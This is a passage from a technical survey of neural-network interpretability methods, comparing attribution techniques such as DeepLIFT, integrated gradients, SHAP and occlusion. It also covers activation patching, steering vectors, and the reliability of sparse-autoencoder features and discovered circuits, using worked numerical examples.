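DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is equivalent to integrated gradients at each layer, but only approximates it across the whole network. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) states the equivalence, and Ancona and colleagues describe the approximation, so the two accounts don't conflict.

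For a single neuron, DeepLIFT's ratio is the average slope of f between z̄ and z, which is also what integrated gradients averages along its path. Both methods give (3.2, 4.8) in the small network. The trouble begins when one nonlinear neuron feeds another. Let

y = ReLU(x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2)

with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), so that the output rises from 0 to 2.

DeepLIFT computes an average slope for each neuron separately. The inner neuron's weighted sum goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so its slope is 0.5. The outer neuron's weighted sum goes from −2 to 2 while its output goes from 0 to 2, so its slope is also 0.5. The score of x₁ is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the score of x₂ is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

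Integrated gradients evaluates both neurons along the same path. The inner neuron switches on halfway, and the outer one switches on 60 percent of the way along. Both are on for the last 40 percent, so the scores are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The inner neuron's output stays at zero for the first half of the path, which delays the outer neuron, but DeepLIFT's calculation for the outer neuron treats that output as rising evenly from the start. Each method's scores add up to 2, so checking the total would not reveal the difference.

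The approximation is often close. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between the two methods on most of their networks, but not on an LSTM, a recurrent network that multiplies activations together. They use the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) to show why. Its output rises from 0 at the zero baseline to 3 at (2, 3). In their formulation, DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 3, so the scores add up to 6, twice the change in output. Integrated gradients gives 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 3.

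### Feature removal as a family

Much broader unifications group methods into families without proving them identical. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 methods as ways of removing features from a model and measuring the effect. Three choices specify each method: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarize each feature's influence. Occlusion sets features to zero, measures the prediction, and summarizes each feature's influence by removing it individually. CXPlain does the same but measures the loss, which is the model's error on the example. RISE differs from occlusion only in its summary, scoring each feature by the average prediction when that feature is present.

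Two of the 26 methods, L2X and REAL-X, have identical entries for all three choices, so they may be duplicates. The entries are short labels, however, so someone would still have to compare the full procedures. The list also contains jingles, where one name covers different methods. LIME replaces absent features with default values for images but with random draws for tables. The 2009 version of IME trained a separate model for every subset of features, while the 2010 version filled in absent features with uniformly random values.

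Covert and colleagues say that methods often differ only in "minor, interchangeable design choices". The choices are interchangeable in that any combination defines a working method, and Covert and colleagues combined them to build more than 60 new methods. But changing a single choice can change the scores completely, as with interventional and conditional SHAP, which differ only in how they remove features.

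### Local approximation as a family

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, unify eight methods as fitting a simple model g to the network f near one input:

g* = the g that minimizes the average of loss(f, g), over a neighbourhood of x

In all eight methods, g is linear and its coefficients are the attribution scores. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in the loss, which compares either the outputs of f and g or their gradients. LIME, KernelSHAP (an estimator of Shapley scores) and occlusion switch features on and off. Integrated gradients scales the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1. SmoothGrad adds normally distributed noise to copies of the input and averages the gradient over them.

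This framework does include one close duplicate. C-LIME adds the same noise as SmoothGrad but fits a line to the network's outputs and never uses its gradients. For normally distributed noise ξ with variance σ², the least-squares coefficients are

w = average of f(x + ξ)ξ / σ²

By Stein's lemma, this equals the average gradient of f over the noisy copies, which is SmoothGrad's score. The two methods therefore estimate the same quantity. With a limited number of copies, their estimates still differ and one may be more reliable than the other, but a large disagreement that persists as copies are added would indicate a bug. Some other methods in the family become equal only in a limit. SmoothGrad approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks, and integrated gradients approaches gradient times input as the range of scaling shrinks towards the actual input.

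Methods in the family can disagree even on a linear model. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover the model's coefficients, while the other five recover the coefficients multiplied by the input. This difference reversed the ranking of a and b in the toy model 3a + 0.5b.

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for models more complex than g. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between f and the closest simple model. Choosing the "best" of the eight methods therefore requires choosing a neighbourhood first.

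They leave out DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) because these methods can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, while a local approximation depends only on the function. The exclusion is right for the methods in general. But ε-LRP on a ReLU network is gradient times input, one of the eight methods in the family, so whether a method belongs can depend on the network.

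### Fourteen methods and two functions

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) covers methods that the other two frameworks omit, including DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and Grad-CAM. It expresses the network's output as a Taylor expansion around a baseline, a sum of terms such as 3x₁, x₂² and x₁x₂. Terms with one variable are independent effects, and terms with several are interaction effects. Each attribution score is a weighted sum of these effects.

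The methods differ mostly in how they treat interaction terms. Shapley scores divide each term equally among its variables. Integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ receives two thirds of x₁²x₂. Occlusion gives every variable the whole term, because removing any variable removes the term.

Two functions with a single term each are enough to separate four methods. The input is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0).

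| Method | f = x₁x₂, output 6 | f = x₁²x₂, output 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (6, 6) | (24, 12) |
| Occlusion | (6, 6) | (12, 12) |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 3) | (8, 4) |
| Shapley | (3, 3) | (6, 6) |

For the second function, the gradient is 2x₁x₂ = 12 for x₁ and x₁² = 4 for x₂. Multiplying by the inputs gives (24, 12).

Someone who tested only x₁x₂ would conclude that the four methods are only two distinct methods. More tests on polynomials in which no variable has an exponent above 1, such as x₁x₂x₃ or x₁ + 5x₂x₃, would not correct this mistake. Gradient times input and occlusion agree on all of these because changing one variable while the others stay fixed changes the output at a constant rate. Integrated gradients and Shapley agree because all the exponents in a term are equal. A useful test function needs unequal exponents, and more generally it should vary the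 property that the two formulas treat differently.

The table also shows a problem with the claim that all fourteen methods redistribute the same terms. Deng and colleagues list gradient times input as allocating only first-order terms. Around the baseline (0, 0), x₁x₂ has no first-order terms, so the scores would be (0, 0), not (6, 6). Their proof for this method expands the function around the input, whereas the proofs for occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley expand it around the baseline. The methods can all be written in terms of Taylor expansions, but they do not divide up one fixed set of effects.

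The choice of expansion point also explains why Deng and colleagues described single-feature occlusion differently in their two papers. In 2021 they classed it among the methods that do not consider interactions, and in 2023 they said it counts every interaction in full. So a statement that a method "accounts for interactions" is incomplete without the expansion point.

They checked the 2023 formulas for seven methods using expansion terms up to second order. The average error was at most 0.16 percent on polynomial models and 2.69 percent on a small sigmoid network. The baseline was the input plus random noise. A short expansion usually becomes less accurate as the baseline gets farther from the input, so a blank-image baseline could produce larger errors. They did not test the methods that pass scores backwards, because most of those results describe one layer at a time. Their summary table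 gives DeepLIFT and integrated gradients the same formula, and a reader who missed the one-layer restriction would wrongly treat them as the same method.

### Equal scores without equal formulas

Attribution methods with different formulas can give identical scores because of the network they are applied to. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and occlusion are all equivalent on a linear model with a zero baseline. They found nearly the same agreement on a shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. This network behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing regardless of context. An LSTM trained on the same reviews reached the same accuracy of 87.3 percent, but DeepLIFT and integrated gradients diverged on it. The agreement on the shallow network therefore doesn't justify dropping either method for other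 networks.

Methods can also agree on an answer that misses something important. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, describe a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack:

y = ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ = 1 means that the patient has chest pain, and x₂ = 1 means that the pain gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both are present, the weighted sum is −0.1 and the output is 0. Gradient times input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give attributions of (0, 0). Their results must be the same because this is a ReLU unit without a bias.

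Occlusion gives (0, −0.9), because removing x₂ would raise the output from 0 to 0.9. The Shapley scores, (0.45, −0.45), show that the two symptoms push the output in opposite directions. The zeros from gradient-based methods are correct for small changes to the input, since the unit stays off, but they would mislead a doctor who took them to mean that neither symptom affected the prediction. Dejl and colleagues report that in the multilayer networks they analyzed, an average of 49 percent of neurons had conflicts that gradient-based methods miss.

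### Names for interventions on activations

Some methods that change a network's internal activations also have more than one name. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one input, saves an activation, and pastes it into the same place during a run on another input. The score is the change in the output. "Interchange intervention" is another name for this operation, and causal tracing is a special case of it. Researchers who use different names tend to choose different inputs and measure different things.

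| Name | Run that receives the activation | Source of the activation | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Any input | Any other input | Change in the output |
| Interchange intervention | An ordinary input | A second ordinary input | Match with the output that a proposed causal model predicts |
| Causal tracing | A prompt with noise added to some of its words | The same prompt without noise | Recovery of the original answer's probability |

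Two methods give the same score if they use the same inputs, location and measurement, but their results may differ if any of these do. For example, causal tracing and patching between two ordinary prompts may point to different components, because the noise used in causal tracing can put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces.

The direction of the paste also matters, and the name "activation patching" covers both directions. Suppose the output is h₁ × h₂, where both components are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Pasting the clean h₁ into the corrupted run leaves the output at 0, so h₁ appears to do nothing. Pasting the corrupted h₁ into the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so h₁ appears essential. The second procedure is occlusion applied to an internal component, with the corrupted activation as the baseline. Attribution patching, a faster approximation,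 multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations. This is gradient times input with a nonzero baseline, and it can fail for the same reason that gradient times input failed for x₁²x₂.

### Steering directions from differences of means

A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more requests. One common choice, the difference-in-means vector, is the average activation on prompts that show the behaviour minus the average on prompts that don't. Contrastive activation addition matches the prompts in pairs and averages the differences within pairs. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the two methods give identical vectors when they use the same prompts, layer and word position. The original form of activation addition applies the same formula to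 a single pair.

Other methods start from the same data but can give a different vector. A mass-mean probe uses the difference of means to classify activations, and one version also adjusts for how much each activation varies. If the difference is (2, 2) and the two uncorrelated activations have variances of 1 and 4, the adjusted vector is (2, 0.5). Some implementations take the first principal component of the paired differences, the direction in which they vary most. For the differences (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), the mean is (2, 0). Standard principal component analysis subtracts this mean first, so the first component points along (0, 1), at a right angle to the difference of means. Without that subtraction, it points along (1, 0), like the mean.

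Even the same vector can be used for different interventions. Adding (2, 0) to an activation of (3, 1) gives (5, 1), while removing the activation's component along that direction gives (0, 1). Adding shifts every activation by the same amount, but removal changes each one by the size of its component along the direction. Two papers that report effects of "the same direction" may therefore describe different experiments.

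## Measuring agreement within and between methods

Unless two methods have been proved equivalent, researchers have to measure how closely they agree by experiment. If a method's scores change each time it runs, they will also differ from another method's scores, even when both methods target the same quantity. The experiment should therefore start by comparing each method's scores across repeated runs.

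### What to vary and how to score the result

Researchers measure a method's reliability by repeating it while changing something that should not affect the result. They have to decide which changes qualify, because some alter the quantity the method computes.

| Change | Example | Likely meaning of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | New starting weights for a sparse autoencoder | Noise |
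| Sample of inputs | Another set of prompts for finding a circuit | Too few prompts, or behaviour that varies between prompts |
| Hyperparameters | 50 steps instead of 200 for integrated gradients | Too coarse an approximation |
| Baseline | A blurred image instead of a black one | A different question |

Some hyperparameters, such as the width of the neighbourhood in LIME, also change the question.

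If each run scores every feature, the usual measure of reliability is the correlation between runs. If each run selects a set, such as the edges of a circuit, the usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten items that share five have an index of 5/15 = 0.33, even though they share half of each list. Either measure needs a chance level for comparison, since two random lists can overlap a lot when there are few items to choose from.

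A method can easily be highly reliable without measuring anything useful. The plain gradient has no random component, so it always gives the same heatmap for the same network and image, but so would a program that highlighted the centre of every image.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

Charles Spearman published a formula in 1904 for estimating how strongly two measures would correlate if neither contained noise:

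corrected correlation = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

Here r₁₂ is the observed correlation between the two methods, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are their reliabilities. Suppose two attribution methods have reliabilities of .60 and .70 and correlate .45. The corrected correlation is

.45 / √(.60 × .70) = .45 / .648 = .69

The denominator, about .65, is also the highest correlation we should expect even if these methods measured exactly the same quantity. The observed correlation of .45 corresponds to 20 percent shared variance, but without noise the methods would share about 48 percent. That is still far from 100 percent, so noise explains only part of the disagreement.

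The formula assumes that the two methods' errors are independent. If both methods use the same 50 prompts and those prompts are unusual, the errors will go in the same direction and inflate the observed correlation. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of .70 would give a corrected value of 1.08. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so this result would suggest shared errors or underestimated reliabilities.

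Averaging repeated runs of one method reduces its noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k runs has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one run. Averaging four runs of each method would raise a reliability of .60 to .86 and one of .70 to .90. The correlation between the two methods should then rise from .45 to about .61. If it stays near .45, the original reliability estimates were probably too low.

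### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, and only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. They found that the learned features depended on the seed in three language models, with two datasets and several types of autoencoder.

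Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated reliability for each feature separately. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order. A feature is a direction, and they counted it as reappearing in another run if some feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Many features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

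The 75 percent does not contradict the 30 percent. The network in the newer study is much smaller and its autoencoders have an eighth as many features. The type of autoencoder also makes a difference, as the newer study's results for GPT-2 show:

| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Variance reconstructed | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
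| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Of the four autoencoders, it reconstructs the network's activations best but is the least reliable, so choosing an autoencoder by reliability alone would mean accepting worse reconstruction. More training reduced the share of TopK features that almost never reappear, but the share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion training tokens.

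The unstable features also matter less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for unstable features activating less often. Deleting the stable ones still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatic explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features. These results are reassuring about the average unstable feature, but an auditor looking for a rare behaviour may be interested in features that seldom activate.

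Features that change from run to run can still span the same subspace. Suppose one run finds two features in a plane, at 0 and 90 degrees, and another finds two at 60 and 150 degrees. The feature at 60 degrees is 30 degrees from the one at 90, close enough to count as a match. The feature at 150 degrees is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so it does not match. Yet both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one run occupy much the same subspace as those of another. They then built artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a plane can make the learned features unstable, but not that it accounts for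 all the unstable features in GPT-2.

A claim that a network represents something within a certain subspace may be reliable even when a claim about one particular feature is not. A plausible explanation does not show that a feature is reliable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic explanations could still score highly.

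### Circuits found from different samples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether circuit discovery gives the same circuit when the prompts change. The methods they studied score each connection, or edge, between a network's components by how much the output changes when the edge carries its value from a corrupted prompt. The methods estimate this change with attribution patching (the gradient approximation described earlier) or a version of it that uses integrated gradients. They then average the scores over prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges.

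The researchers drew 100 new samples, with replacement, from each set of prompts and repeated the whole procedure. Across three small language models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72 percent of their edges. The average index was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, although the paraphrasing average excludes one of the three tasks.

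Part of this variation comes from the networks themselves, since an edge may matter more for some prompts than for others. When Méloux and colleagues computed edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With the gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the uncertainty to a tenth of the mean. Much of the instability probably comes from the selection step, because a tiny change in score can move an edge across the cut-off.

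Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They acknowledge that their index counts every edge equally and might not detect a stable core surrounded by edges that vary between resamples.

A fixed threshold like this can mislead when chance overlap is high. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) examined transformers trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They grouped the connections in each circuit by layer and type and compared the top ten groups. Extracting a circuit twice from the same network gave a Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.80, almost enough to pass, but random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77. Taking the midpoints, the extraction achieved only (0.79 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 13 percent of the possible improvement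 over chance. The problem is smaller for individual edges in GPT-2 small, which has tens of thousands of them, so two small random circuits would hardly overlap.

Ties can produce an even larger error. Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary network with one in which 75 percent of the weights were zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit, and the lists had a Jaccard index of 0.666. Most of this overlap came from the way the program broke ties, not from the networks using the same heads. Many heads had equal counts, and the program took them in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same low-numbered heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, although the circuits and their scores had not changed. A separate analysis without ties gave 0.006, against a chance level of 0.005.

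Some coarser results were reproducible. Sheng and Fu trained models under three conditions and ranked the conditions by circuit size. The ranking was the same in two separate extractions of their most compact type of circuit. A procedure can therefore be reliable for comparing the sizes of circuits but much less reliable for identifying their parts, so researchers should measure reliability for the claim they intend to make.

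### Six measures of agreement between methods

Correlation is one way to compare two methods, but it may not match what users care about. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as a disagreement. Nearly all of them said that scores are not comparable across methods, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are on different scales. The data scientists looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures.

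Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision, and each ranks five features by the size of their scores:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (+) | Income (+) |
| 2 | Debt (−) | Debt (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Years in job (−) |
| 4 | Savings (+) | Age (+) |
| 5 | Years in job (−) | Savings (+) |

Four of the measures use only the top k features. With k = 4, they give:

| Measure | Fraction of the top k features that | Features that count | Value |
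|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | appear in both lists | Income, debt, age | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | appear in both at the same rank | Income, debt | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | appear in both with the same sign | Income, age | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | appear in both with the same rank and sign | Income | 0.25 |

The other two measures can be computed on any set of features the user chooses. For all five features here, the rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient) is 0.70. Pairwise rank agreement, the fraction of pairs that both methods put in the same order, is 0.80 (eight of the ten pairs).

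One pair of explanations can therefore score from 0.25 to 0.80, and the measures also have different chance levels. For two random rankings, the expected rank correlation is 0, the expected pairwise agreement is 0.5, and the expected feature agreement is k divided by the number of features. When k is five and there are seven features, feature agreement averages 0.71 by chance and cannot fall below 0.6.

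### What the 2022 study found

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used four datasets:

- COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants
- German Credit, with twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants
- AG News, a set of 127,600 sentences from news articles
- 1,449 photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection

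For the two tabular datasets, they trained logistic regressions, neural networks, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, and applied the gradient-based methods only to the logistic regressions and neural networks. The text model was an LSTM and the image model was ResNet-18. They increased the number of samples for each method until its scores stopped changing much, so sampling noise explains little of the remaining disagreement.

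On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, whatever the measure or model. The formulas predict this split, because only gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply gradients by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

Agreement was worse on the news articles. For the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features. Chance could account for some of that trend, because the feature agreement expected from random rankings is about 0.25 for the top 11 of 44 words, compared with 0.71 for the top five of seven features, which they used for COMPAS.

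For photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, was 0.90. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001. Because the two pairs also use different methods, this comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from scoring regions instead of pixels.

In the interviews, 21 of the 25 data scientists said they had often met such disagreements. Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to another 25 people from universities and companies. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67 percent of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7 percent. A third of their reasons were about a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition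 is a particular problem when the goal is to find out whether a model does something unexpected.

The study's most quoted figure is that 86 percent of practitioners either used arbitrary rules to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them. That figure represents 12 of the 14 participants who said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to decide. The other two used a measure of faithfulness.

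The study's measurements are now mainly of historical interest because its only language model was an LSTM classifier. Méloux and colleagues provide newer figures for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with a billion parameters. They ran seven combinations of circuit-finding method and settings on each task, then compared the most typical of the resulting circuits with the other six. When the task was to complete a date range with a later year, the Jaccard index ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. The lowest value came from two circuits, with 10 and 28 edges, that shared only 3. Both reproduced the model's answers on about 80 percent of inputs, so neither was preferable on performance. For subject–verb agreement, the index ranged from 0.53 to 0.96, but those circuits failed to reproduce the model's answers about three quarters of the time, so their agreement is little evidence of how the model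 does the task.

### Removing disagreement by regrouping features

Much of the disagreement between methods comes from interactions between features. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two methods fill in absent features in the same way and measure the same behaviour of the model, their scores for a feature can differ only because of interactions involving that feature. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) extends this line of work to groups of features, such as patches of an image. It proves that interactions between groups cause the disagreements and shows how to choose groups that reduce them.

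Take the model f = x₁x₂ + 5x₃ with the input (2, 3, 1) and a baseline of zero, so the output is 11. Three methods score the features as follows, first separately and then with x₁ and x₂ treated as one group:

| Method | x₁, x₂, x₃ separately | Group {x₁, x₂}, then x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Add one feature or group to the baseline | 0, 0, 5 | 6, 5 |
| Shapley | 3, 3, 5 | 6, 5 |
| Occlusion | 6, 6, 5 | 6, 5 |

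The three methods disagree about x₁ and x₂ because they divide the product x₁x₂ differently. They agree once the whole product belongs to one group. Laberge and Ahmad also prove that removing all interactions between groups leaves a single explanation that is best by every faithfulness measure they consider.

Regrouping cannot remove every disagreement. The gradient and gradient times input ranked the features of 3a + 0.5b in opposite orders, although that model has no interactions. Krishna and colleagues found disagreement between these two methods more consistently than any other. Correlated features also cause disagreement. For the model f = x₁, interventional SHAP gave (4, 0) and conditional SHAP gave (2, 2). Herbinger and colleagues treat dependence between features as a separate source of disagreement.

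Whether regrouping fixes the measurement depends on what someone wanted to know. Suppose the pneumonia classifier gives a high score only when an X-ray contains both the metal marker and a shadow on the lung. The methods would disagree about the marker and the shadow separately. If the two were grouped, all the methods would agree on the group's score, but that score wouldn't show how much the classifier relies on the marker. In the extreme case, a single group containing the whole image gets the same score from every method whose scores add up to the change in output, and that score doesn't show which parts of the image matter.

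Herbinger and colleagues say that explanations of single features and of groups describe "fundamentally different aspects", and they define disagreement only between explanations of the same kind. By that definition, regrouping changes the question, though this can still be an improvement. If the output depends on x₁x₂, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between the two features, but the question of how much they contribute together at least has a clear answer. Laberge and Ahmad themselves ask how to interpret a group's contribution near the end of their conference slides.

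Another approach keeps the features separate but explains the model in one region of the data at a time. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, by Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, uses a decision tree to find regions with weaker interactions between features. In an example from Herbinger and colleagues, a model contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. Methods disagree about x₁ over the whole dataset, but they all give it a score of 3x₁ when x₂ = 1 and −3x₁ when x₂ = −1. This also changes the question from the effect of x₁ in general to its effect given x₂. For the X-ray, the question would become how much the marker matters when the lung has a shadow, which is closer to what the hospital wants to know than a single score for the marker and shadow together.

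### Why consensus does not establish validity

Some researchers try to settle disagreements between methods by combining their results. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, convert each method's scores to ranks and average the ranks. They also propose giving more weight to methods that agree with the others.

That rule rewards duplicates. Suppose five methods explain a prediction of a ReLU network without biases. Four of them are gradient times input, ε-LRP, and DeepLIFT and integrated gradients with zero baselines, which must give identical scores on such a network. The fifth is occlusion. Let the agreement score be 1 between any two of the four and 0.2 between each of them and occlusion. AGREE measures confidence in a method by its average agreement with all five, including itself:

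each of the four: (4 × 1 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.84  
occlusion: (4 × 0.2 + 1) / 5 = 0.36

Occlusion gets 0.36 / 3.72 of the total weight, or about 10 percent. It would get 20 percent in a simple average, and 50 percent if the four duplicates counted as one method. Adding another method with the same formula as the duplicates would reduce its share further.

The majority of methods can also be wrong on an important point. For the second symptom in the heart-attack unit described earlier, the four methods each gave a score of 0 and occlusion gave −0.9. Averaging the five scores would give −0.18, or −0.45 if the four duplicates counted as one.

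Averaging methods with different targets causes another problem. The average of the interventional scores (4, 0) and the conditional scores (2, 2) is (3, 1), which would be the correct conditional scores if the features had a correlation of 0.5. In that example the correlation is 1, so the average is not correct for either target. Averaging works well for repeated runs of one method because their errors are partly independent and tend to cancel, but a difference between targets is not an error, so averaging does not remove it.

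Pooling runs of a single method has improved its reliability. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several autoencoders, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them to initialize a new one. After brief training, the new autoencoder had far fewer unstable features than a standard one and reconstructed the activations about as well. The result does not show that the features correspond to anything the network uses.

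Pirie and colleagues tested their combined scores by using them as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each case based on the most similar known cases. They took stable or better predictions as a sign of good agreement. But this tests whether the features help predict the label in the data, which they can do even if the network doesn't use them. In the earlier example of a duplicated spreadsheet column, the classifier would do equally well with either copy, whichever one the network uses.

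Developers can even train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making the amount of disagreement an adjustable setting during training. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but because the developer has optimized for agreement between the methods used in training, an auditor would need evidence from methods not used in training.

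## Testing whether a method tells different things apart

An edge detector is a program that highlights sharp changes in an image's brightness. Two copies run on the chest X-ray would both highlight the outline of the metal marker, and their results would be identical every time. They would pass any test of reliability or convergence, but they use only the image and have no access to the classifier, so their agreement is no evidence of what the classifier does.

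Discriminant validity also requires a method's scores to change when there is a meaningful change in the classifier, the class or the feature. The best-known test of this for heatmaps changes the classifier and checks whether the heatmaps change too.

### The randomization test of 2018

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some methods' heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector. They reasoned that if a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the heatmap. Their main test goes as follows:

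1. Compute the heatmap of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Continue downwards until the whole network is random. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 steps.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original, using rank correlations with and without the signs of the scores and two measures of image similarity.

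They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact, with similar results.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same kind of network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If a method gives the same heatmaps for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the method cannot be explaining how images relate to labels.

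| Method | Heatmap after randomizing the weights | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Changes substantially | Pass |
| Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes | Fail |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Keeps the outline of the object but loses the pattern of signs | Mixed |

Guided Backprop computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop result by the Grad-CAM heatmap.

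The mixed results come from multiplying by the input. Suppose an image has four black pixels (0) and two white ones (1), and the gradients at the white pixels are 2 and 1 for the trained network and 1 and −3 for a random network. Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1) for the trained network and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −3) for the random one. The rank correlation is .20 with the signs, but .92 without them, because the black pixels get zero from any network. A heatmap of absolute values would show the same two bright pixels for both networks.

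Even the plain gradient can trace edges in a random network. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on the pattern of nearby ReLUs that are on. This pattern stays the same across a uniform region and changes at an edge. A heatmap that follows an object's outline therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything about the object.

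### What later work changed

The 2018 verdicts are now history, because several of them depended on how Adebayo and colleagues set up the test.

Some tasks can hide the difference between a trained network's heatmap and a random network's. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the image, so both heatmaps may highlight it even when the trained network's heatmap is correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, added a shape to some of the images and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from a random network's. Guided Backprop also passed the test on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. The paper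 shows example heatmaps and doesn't measure their similarity, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop ignores the model.

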